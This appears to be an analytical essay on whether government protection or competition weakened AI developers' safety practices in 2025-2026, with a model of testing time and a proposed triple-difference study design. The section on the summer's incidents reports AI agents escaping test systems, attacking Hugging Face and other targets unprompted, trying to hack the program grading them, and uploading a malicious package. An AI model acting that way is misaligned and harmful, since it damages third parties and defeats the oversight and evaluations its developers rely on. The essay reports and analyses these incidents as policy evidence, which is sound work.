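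Anthropic had relaxed parts of its policy under two administrations, well before the Pentagon threatened it, which suggests that political favour was not the main influence. In October 2024, under President Biden, it extended the maximum time between full evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, under President Trump and before the Pentagon award, it decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes. It said that frequent evaluations had left too little time to improve the tests, and that theft by insiders added little to the particular risks that ASL-3 covers.

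Anthropic did not restore the pledge in the days after the designation, but this is weak evidence. The rewrite had taken about a year from Karnofsky's first push, so a reversal within a week was unlikely. In April 2026 the company was cautious with its new model Mythos, which it offered for defensive cybersecurity work after briefing senior officials. Anthropic may have become more careful because it had lost protection, but it could equally have been responding to a more dangerous model or trying to repair relations with the government.

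### Coercion and protection

The Pentagon's threats introduce coercion as a cause distinct from competition and moral hazard. A government can make a developer less careful by threatening to impose losses unless the developer changes its conduct. Moral hazard can arise when the government instead protects the developer by bearing losses that the developer would otherwise suffer.

In the model of testing time, coercion can raise k, the cost of delay. If officials imposed a $1 billion penalty for each month a developer withheld an AI model they wanted, k would double and testing would fall from 2.3 months to 1.6, the same reduction that competition or protection caused in the earlier examples.

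Coercion, however, should change the policies that officials object to, and they objected to the restrictions on military use in Anthropic's usage policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risk, and dropping its promise to pause would not have given the Pentagon either of the uses it wanted. If the threats had caused the loosening, Anthropic would probably have given way on surveillance and autonomous weapons and left its safety framework alone. Instead, it kept those restrictions and loosened the framework.

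The Pentagon had some influence on the usage policy, since Anthropic gave up most of its other military restrictions during the negotiations. Ordinary bargaining could explain this, because any large customer can ask for better terms. But an ordinary customer could not order the rest of the government to stop buying from Anthropic, or forbid its own contractors to deal with the company.

A coerced company loosens its practices to keep or regain the government's favour, whereas moral hazard predicts that favour comes first and looser practices follow. Comparing military suppliers in March 2026 would therefore have been misleading, because OpenAI and xAI were in favour after accepting broader uses of their models than Anthropic had.

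Government inaction had a separate effect. When Anthropic blamed an anti-regulatory climate, it meant that no law would make rivals take the same precautions, not that officials had ordered it to drop its pledge. A careful company would therefore be the only one delayed. This competitive pressure had a political cause, and it could have shaped the policy even if Anthropic had never worked for the Pentagon.

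### Expecting punishment and rescue together

The dispute is also mixed evidence that Anthropic lost its protection. Hegseth threatened either to exclude the company as a danger to national security or to compel its services because national security required them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this contradiction as a reason to doubt that officials saw Anthropic as a saboteur. For Anthropic's managers, it was also a sign that the government badly wanted their product.

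Officials' later actions supported the same conclusion. Michael kept negotiating after the designation. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. However, Hegseth had said at the February meeting that he had many other suppliers.

A manager at Anthropic could reasonably have thought that after a disaster the government might be either hostile or helpful. If Anthropic expected a hostile government to impose penalties that raised its total loss to 1.5 times the harm, its expected loss before testing would rise from $10 billion to $15 billion, and it would test for 2.7 months instead of 2.3. If it thought the government was equally likely to do this or to absorb half of the harm, the two possibilities would cancel out and it would still test for 2.3 months. An outsider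 who knew only that relations had worsened could not tell which of these beliefs the managers held.

Officials who need Claude could also rescue the models without rescuing Anthropic's owners. The threat to compel supply could even have made managers more careful to avoid an accident, if they took it as a sign that the state might seize control.

Compulsion can give a company some protection, though, because the Defense Production Act shields companies from liability for harm that results from obeying an order under it. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), two companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military asked the government to repay what they had spent settling veterans' lawsuits. The Supreme Court refused, holding that the Act gives companies a defence in court but no right to reimbursement. If Hegseth had forced Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions,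 the company might therefore have gained a defence against claims over the military version that it did not have for the public one.

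## Developers that slowed down or asked for limits in 2026

Anthropic paused some of its training within six months of dropping its pledge to pause. OpenAI also stopped some work that summer, and by the end of November both companies were asking for limits that would apply to their rivals as well as themselves. A developer that expected the state to bear nearly all the cost of a disaster would have little reason to stop work or ask for limits.

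### Pauses after the summer's incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several companies broke out of the closed systems where developers were testing them. In the most serious case, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within a year a more capable group could take over the internet. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

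Both companies then cut back on reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause. Anthropic stopped using its riskier practice environments for several weeks. By September it had resumed most of this training, but it kept some environments closed until staff could review them or improve the monitoring. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to disclose such a pause.

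Anthropic also paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, because the incidents had happened during testing. An outsider who measured care by days of testing would have recorded this as a decline in care.

Delayed releases can mislead in the other direction. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. Anthropic had no plans at the time to release a model called Model 2, but its staff used it heavily for coding and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A developer that keeps a model for its own staff gives up sales but can still use it to get ahead of its rivals.

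In June, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals (The Hacker News, 2026), so this interruption was not an act of restraint.

### What Anthropic held back in November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) disclosed several further restrictions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. These were separate measures, although some news reports treated them as a single six-week pause in releasing a model.

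| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve alignment and security against theft |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | The filters were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it tested the model and strengthened monitoring | To limit the risks from use by its own staff |
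| Use of new frontier models to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | To study each model before it helps build the next |

The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage showing that the pause in releases is a separate decision with no end date.

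Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added in a footnote that smaller-scale research had continued and would recover some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is less impressed. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause in AI research. The group estimates from its model that the pretraining delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, the group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar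 work by about four.

These estimates are compatible with Amodei's, because a model can arrive six weeks late while the research behind it continues almost as fast as before. Lifland's figure matters more for public safety, but the delay to a company's own product is more relevant to judging its incentives, because it shows what the company was willing to give up.

Anthropic may also have given up less by delaying than it seems. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have moved its chips to later stages of training anyway. Records of how Anthropic used those chips from November to January could settle this. The company has given outside evaluators, including METR, "employee-like access" to its models, so they may be able to check, if that access extends to training schedules and they are free to publish what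 they find.

Other measures are harder to explain as ordinary scheduling. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security and monitoring. It had already moved dozens in the preceding months. Gangwar reports that the company also fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters. Moving researchers away from building models is better evidence of restraint than the security work, because it slows Anthropic's own products, while the security work also protects the company's most valuable property from its rivals.

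Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the business, and some may have welcomed a lower risk of accidents. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. It is impossible to tell from one morning's price how much each of these factors contributed.

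### Limits that would bind everyone

According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic had argued earlier that a laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less than a coordinated pause, because its competitors would overtake it. In his September essay, Amodei therefore asked for more than voluntary action. He committed Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators and called on companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

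By November, Amodei had outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model with significantly greater abilities to help improve later models. Anthropic is itself trying out a 14-day wait. Amodei still called stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

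On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards work before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

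A limit needs a measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested basing it partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

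A model that always gives the right continuation a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4. At 50%, the perplexity is 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity for developers' models.

A perplexity limit could miss some gains in ability, because reinforcement learning can make a model better at a task without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Developers held to such a limit might do more reinforcement learning, which both companies had cut back after the summer's incidents. The regulatory ratios of American banks had a similar flaw, since they did not distinguish risky mortgages from safe ones.

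### Are these requests for protection?

Companies that ask for regulation often want rules that suit them. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture. Critics can also point to his September statement that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If all developers slow down together, none loses customers to a faster rival.

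In the same essay, Amodei called some forms of coordination between companies "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. He may have been referring to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

An exemption from antitrust law would protect developers from claims that they had harmed customers by coordinating, but it would not cover the cost of an accident.

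The two kinds of protection have opposite effects in the model of testing time. A law that halved the cost of delay by slowing every developer would lengthen testing from 2.3 months to 3.0, as would a clear lead over rivals. If the law also spared companies that complied with it three quarters of the cost of harm, testing would fall to 1.6 months, shorter than with no law, unless the law set a longer minimum.

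*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that a company should remain liable for harm even if it has complied with the law. He also wants states to stay free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company seeking protection from the cost of accidents would be more likely to ask for weaker liability and limits on state rules. Amodei could still privately hope for leniency, and his position is not evidence of what OpenAI wants.

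The power to block a release would restrain even a developer that expected a rescue, because it does not depend on fear of losses. A company that planned to take advantage of state protection would have no reason to ask for such a rule, unless it expected officials not to enforce it.

It is also unclear which companies would gain commercially. Large companies can afford auditors and embedded evaluators more easily than small ones, which would favour the present leaders. But the proposed waiting period would most restrict the company with the most capable model, and could give rivals a few months behind it time to catch up.

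Other critics think Anthropic has shown too little restraint. Days before its shares began trading in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published a statement saying that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Nolan reports that several safety researchers had broken with the company, some because they thought it had pushed the whole industry in that direction.

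Amodei generally answers such criticism by saying that a leading company can raise standards at other companies. When recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this method but objects that a company racing to stay in front also makes its rivals race.

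### Alarm, liability, investors and elections

Fear of what the AI models might do best explains the summer pauses, which came soon after the incidents and applied to the kinds of training and testing that seemed most dangerous. In the model's terms, the developers had raised their estimate of H, the expected harm. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, which could explain why Anthropic set a higher standard in November without a new incident.

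Fear of liability may also have contributed. According to Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, President Trump and others point out that companies could face civil or criminal liability for unsafe products. The summer's incidents made that risk more concrete, because the agents had attacked other organisations' systems.

If the developers paused because they feared liability, they presumably did not expect the state to shield them from the courts. But an outsider could not distinguish such a pause from one prompted only by alarm at the incidents.

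The listing exposed Anthropic to pressure both to be cautious and to move quickly. Shareholders have reason to fear an accident, and the company warned of one in its prospectus. But Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic faced pressure to keep offering better models to justify their valuations, so investor scrutiny could have made Anthropic less willing to wait.

Calls for federal limits became more serious after the November elections. In September, President Trump had written "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he would not slow AI down, so a company could ask for limits without much risk of getting them. After the elections, Democrats were about to take control of the House, and their leader had promised to make AI regulation a top priority. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also notes growing calls for restrictions. A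 developer that expects a law has reason to influence it, and is more credible if it already follows part of what it proposes.

Wanting relief from competition explains well why developers asked for common limits, but not why Anthropic delayed on its own. In its February policy, Anthropic promised to delay mainly if it had a clear lead or if its rivals had shown that their own models were safe. Neither condition seems to have been met in November, so Anthropic apparently did more than its policy required. Competition may still have led it to keep the delay short and continue the research.

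### How protection can survive a slowdown

A developer can become more careful and still be less careful than it would be without protection. In the model, the developer tests for 2.3 months without protection and 1.6 months when the state covers half of the harm. Suppose a series of incidents then leads it to raise its estimate of the harm from $10 billion to $30 billion. It now tests for 2.7 months with the protection, but would test for 3.4 months without it. An outsider who saw testing rise from 1.6 months to 2.7 might conclude that there was no moral hazard, although the protection still reduces testing by 0.7 months, as it did before.

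The slowdown counts against the stronger claim that expected protection decides everything developers do. If the state bore 99% of the harm, this developer would not test at all, even after the incidents, because its share of the $30 billion would be $0.3 billion, less than the cost of one month's delay. A developer that slows down to avoid losses must therefore expect to bear a meaningful part of them. The inference is weaker if it slowed down for publicity, or because its managers cared about the victims regardless of who paid.

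Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI adds a little evidence. Moral hazard predicts that Anthropic, which the government had banned, would be more careful than OpenAI, which had a classified military agreement. Anthropic's measures in November fit this prediction. But OpenAI also paused training in the summer, even though it was in favour with the government. Anthropic had been out of favour since February but began pausing training only after the July incidents.

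## A study design that could separate protection from competition

Researchers looking back over 2025 and 2026 could find support for either explanation, depending on which dates, models and clauses they chose to count. A better study would fix those choices before anyone saw the results. It would also compare each developer's testing for catastrophic risks with its testing for faults that customers notice, since a developer that expects state protection has more reason to neglect the catastrophic risks.

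### Collecting the evidence

The researchers would first publish a plan that defines their measures. They could measure tail-risk testing as the number of days between evaluators' first access to a nearly finished model and its launch, counting only tests for catastrophic dangers. They could take the definition of catastrophic from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government, but the researchers should include it, because military suppliers may have the most reason to expect protection. They could measure product testing as the number of days that customers and staff spend checking whether the same model is accurate, fast and useful.

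The plan must also specify whether to compare days or percentages. Cutting a test from 30 days to 24 and cutting one from 20 days to 16 are both reductions of a fifth, but the first removes six days and the second removes four. In the earlier model of testing time, a higher cost of delay shortens long and short tests by the same number of days if testing reduces both kinds of risk at the same rate, which is a reason to compare days.

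Coders would then score every version of every safety framework. They could use SaferAI's criteria, since Stelling and colleagues give a quotation and a reason for each score. But knowing that the Pentagon has just banned Anthropic may change how a coder reads a vague sentence in its policy. A separate team should therefore remove names, dates and company-specific terms such as "AI Safety Level", shuffle the versions, and give each one to two coders who work independently. Coders who follow the field will still recognise some of the texts. The researchers can ask coders to guess the company and year, and check whether those who guess correctly give different scores.

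The record of releases should include models that a developer delayed, cancelled or kept for its own staff, because a list of launches would leave out some of its most cautious decisions. It should also show where information is missing. A developer that gains protection may stop disclosing how long it tests its models, and excluding models with undisclosed testing times could hide the effect of protection. Researchers could instead calculate the result twice, first assuming that undisclosed tests were as long as the developer's longest known test, then as short as its shortest.

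People who have not seen the testing data should list and date the changes in expected protection and in competition. For each change in protection, they would note which developers and losses it covered, when managers probably heard of it, and whether borrowing costs suggest that lenders believed the protection was real. The list for competition would include rivals' launches, price cuts and the loss of large customers.

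Most of the events of 2025 and 2026 would make poor tests. The White House's refusal of a bailout applied to every developer, so there is no rival with less protection to compare against, and the Pentagon chose its suppliers partly for their policies. A much better test would be a law or court ruling that shielded some developers but not others from the cost of accidents, on a date they had not chosen. The end of the German savings banks' guarantees had most of these advantages.

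### A worked example

Suppose the government announces that it will cover part of one developer's losses from a catastrophe. A rival gets no such promise. These numbers of testing days are invented:

| Developer and kind of testing | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected firm, tail risk | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Protected firm, product | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Rival, tail risk | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Rival, product | 20 | 15 | 5 |

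A difference-in-differences comparison of tail-risk testing alone would put the effect of protection at 12 − 6 = 6 days. But the protected firm may have had other reasons to change its testing, such as better tools or a shortage of cash. Those reasons should also show up in its product testing, so the researchers subtract one cut from the other. The protected firm cut tail-risk testing by 8 days more than product testing, and the rival by 1 day more. The estimated effect of protection is the difference between these excess cuts:

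(12 − 4) − (6 − 5) = 7 days

Economists call this a triple difference. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators*, trace it to a 1994 paper by Gruber and explain that it suits cases where a policy applies only when two conditions hold. Here, the developer must have received the promise, and the testing must concern the kind of harm the promise covers.

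The comparison controls for anything that shortens all testing at one firm. It also controls for anything that leads both firms to favour product testing to the same degree, as competition might.

The earlier model predicts a reduction of 7 days if the protected firm comes to believe that the state would bear about a fifth of the harm. A researcher could compare that share with the terms of the announcement. If the government had promised to cover only 1% of the loss, protection would be an unlikely explanation for a reduction of this size.

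### What could bias the estimate

The calculation assumes that without the announcement, the excess cut in tail-risk testing would have been the same at both firms. The firms don't have to be under equal pressure overall. But the estimate can still be biased if they differ in the pressures that change the balance between the two kinds of testing (*Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis*, 2026).

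Competition could easily distort the estimate. Suppose a new company enters the market and takes customers mainly from the protected firm, which responds by cutting tail-risk tests to keep its product tests. If the protected firm's excess cut would have been 5 days without a promise of protection, then protection accounts for only 3 of the 7 days in the estimate, and competition accounts for the other 4. The researchers can reduce this risk by choosing a rival with similar customers and finances. They can also check whether the two firms' excess cuts moved together over earlier releases.

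The study could also underestimate the effect if the protected firm's managers heard about the promise months before the announcement. If they had already reduced tail-risk testing from 30 days to 24, the study would record a cut of only 6 days after the announcement, and the estimate would fall from 7 days to 1. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna recommend using an earlier start date when people know of a change in advance. In practice, the researchers might have to leave out every release between the first reported talks and the announcement.

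The rival may also react to the protected firm. Suppose it would have reduced tail-risk testing only to 27 days on its own, but went to 24 because its framework has a competitor clause and the protected firm had lowered its standards. Without that reaction, the rival's cut in tail-risk testing would have been 2 days smaller than its cut in product testing, and the true effect of protection would be 10 days. The study would estimate only 7 days because it compares the protected firm with a rival that the firm influenced.

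Research on banks by Hakenes and Schnabel and by Gropp and colleagues suggests that protecting one firm can affect a rival even if the rival copies nobody. If the same happened in AI, the comparison would again understate the effect on the protected firm. It would understate the danger to the public even more, because the protection would also have caused the rival's shorter tests.

A reaction in the opposite direction would make the estimated effect too large. An unprotected rival might decide it could not afford an accident, or might advertise itself as the careful alternative. If it kept tail-risk testing at 24 days for these reasons, when it would otherwise have cut it to 21, the estimated effect on the protected firm would be 7 days but the true effect would be 4.

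The rival's first release after the announcement may come before the rival has learned how the protected firm has changed. That release therefore gives a cleaner comparison than later ones, unless the rival reacts to the announcement itself.

### How much six firms can prove

Even a well-measured gap of 7 days might be due to chance. A permutation test measures how unusual the result would be if protection had made no difference. Suppose three of six developers gain protection. The researchers calculate the gap between the average excess cuts of the protected and unprotected firms. They then recalculate it for every other possible group of three, treating those firms as the protected ones. The one-sided p-value is the share of all groups, including the real one, whose gap is at least as large as the real gap.

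*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) gives the number of possible groups. If G is the number of firms and G₁ the number with protection, it is

G! / (G₁!(G − G₁)!)

For three out of six, this comes to 20. The real group is always one of them, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/20, or 0.05. If only one of the six gains protection, there are six possibilities and the lowest p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. (Some researchers leave the real group out of the count. That could give a p-value of zero, which would be a remarkable degree of certainty to draw from six companies.)

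Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. The study with three protected firms could reach 0.05 only if those three had the three largest excess cuts. If an unprotected developer had a larger excess cut than even one of them, the p-value would be at least 0.10. A two-sided test, which also allows for protection making firms more careful, doubles the lowest possible p-value to 0.10. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (Hagemann, 2018) reports that a version of this test performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated groups.

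Recording more releases would measure each firm's conduct more precisely but would not lower these limits, because the number of firms stays the same. Adding firms would lower them. With three protected firms out of 12, there are 220 possible groups, and the lowest p-value is about 0.005. But the extra firms would have to resemble the frontier developers, and there are few of those. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to its strictest obligations. With five companies, two of them protected, the lowest p-value is 0.10.

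Studying several announcements could also help. If one of six developers gained protection in each of two unrelated events, there would be 36 possible combinations and the lowest p-value would be about 0.03. The events would have to be far enough apart that the effects of one didn't spill into the other.

Other statistical methods have the same problem. One well-known method randomly reverses the signs of the estimated effects, and it needs at least six protected firms to reach significance at the 5% level (*Inference with few treated units*, 2025). Some methods can work with a single protected firm by using data from unprotected firms or earlier periods, but they must then assume, for example, that the protected firm's testing times would have varied about as much as in the past. This is a strong assumption when developers' tools and release schedules change every few months.

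Governments also don't assign protection at random, so even a p-value of 0.05 would not have its usual meaning. If officials favour the largest developers, and those developers were going to shorten their safety tests anyway, the protected group will stand out for reasons unrelated to protection. The statistical test is still worth doing, mainly as a minimum standard for the evidence. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that if a result would not be convincing even under random assignment, the data contain no strong evidence of an effect without other strong assumptions.

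### What the laws make public

Because there are so few firms, a good record of how one company made a decision may be more informative than another year of data on testing times. Two sets of rules now require developers to create such records, though outsiders can see only some of them.

SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, has the stronger public requirements. Its fullest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the signatories, and xAI as a signatory to only the safety and security chapter.

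| Record | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Unredacted copy to the EU's AI Office |
| Reasons for changing the framework | Public within 30 days of a material change | In a log of changes, which goes to the AI Office |
| Results of tests for severe risks | Public summary by launch | Full results to the AI Office |
| Time and resources given to evaluators | Not required | Described to the AI Office |
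| How the company decided to release a model | Only its general process | Described to the AI Office |
| Serious incidents | Confidential report to the state | Report to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

Under the EU code, companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information. A group of European Parliament members accused the Commission of allowing last-minute removals of public transparency provisions, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

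The AI Office is therefore better placed than any academic to do the tail-risk half of the study. Its reports should cover how much time evaluators had, a figure outsiders have had to piece together from system cards. It can also ask for records of a company's key decisions on severe risks. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But neither set of rules requires developers to report how long they test for everyday quality, so even the AI Office would have to ask for that data. Publishing the figures without company names would do little to protect confidentiality, since anyone could match them to a handful of well-known launches.

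One provision of the EU code partly covers expected protection. It requires a developer to tell the AI Office whether input from outside actors, including governments, informed its decision to go ahead with a model. An official's assurance that the state would support the company could count as such input, but a vague belief that politicians would step in after a disaster would not, because no outside actor provided it. The developer may also redact this part of its report if national security laws require it, which could hide the conversations with the Pentagon that would be most useful to researchers.

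SB 53 has similar gaps. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models their own staff use. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish incident totals that do not identify the companies involved.

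The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so the records could be least complete for the developers with the closest ties to the government. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law does not require them.

The reasons a company publishes for changing its framework help check other explanations. A company that claims to have learned from experience can cite test results, and one worried about rivals can name them. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes the published reasons somewhat more credible, but it does not require a company to list all its motives.

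### Memos and whistleblowers

A company that expects a rescue is more likely to say so in private. American courts can order both sides in a lawsuit to hand over internal documents, and some of these become public. The most useful document would be a memo, written before a release, that compared the cost of further testing with the losses the company might suffer from an accident.

Suppose the memo estimated the expected harm at $10 billion, counted only $5 billion because the government would probably cover the rest, and recommended a shorter test for that reason. The memo would show that the developer expected government support, how much it expected, and how that affected the recommendation. It would also provide two of the unknowns in the earlier model, the state's share and the expected harm. Its estimate of lost sales might provide the third, the cost of delay.

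Even so, the researchers would need to know who wrote the memo and what happened next. A junior analyst's remark about a bailout proves little if no manager read it. If the managers read it and still tested for the full period, the memo would show that the company expected protection but not that protection made it less careful.

Researchers could conclude much less from failing to find such a memo. Managers may share an assumption without ever writing it down, and lawyers would advise them not to. Discussions with those lawyers are often privileged, so the company can refuse to disclose them. Plaintiffs suing over copyright or a dismissal may never request the relevant files. Expected protection can also influence a company's conduct by making its loans cheaper, even if no manager thinks about a rescue.

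Finding a memo that says expected protection affected a decision is much stronger evidence than finding no memo. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher initially thinks it equally likely that protection did or did not affect the decision. If it did, there is a 20% chance that a lawsuit will turn up a memo saying so. If it did not, there is a 1% chance that a lawsuit will turn up a memo misleadingly suggesting that it did. Finding a memo raises the probability that protection mattered from 50% to about 95%, while finding none lowers it only to about 45%.

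Whistleblowers could reveal conversations that were never written down. SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. But it covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, while the people most likely to hear about an expected rescue work in finance or government relations. Expecting a rescue is also neither a danger in itself nor a violation, so an employee who knew of it might have nothing to report under this law. Other Californian whistleblower protections still apply. In Europe, the experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter considered existing protections too limited and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office.

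Accounts from safety staff can also leave it unclear whether protection or competition weakened a company's safety conduct. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It refers to "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", in a passage quoted in another California Assembly committee analysis. A company has such incentives whether or not it expects the state to pay for its accidents. A researcher interviewing these employees would need to ask what managers said would happen to the company after a disaster, and whether anyone used those statements to argue for an earlier release.

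The absence of a memo would mean more if the surviving records were unusually complete. If they showed that a developer had estimated lost sales, lawsuits, insurance and fines for each possible launch date, and had always assumed it would pay the full cost of an accident, it would be hard to argue that its managers had been relying on the state.
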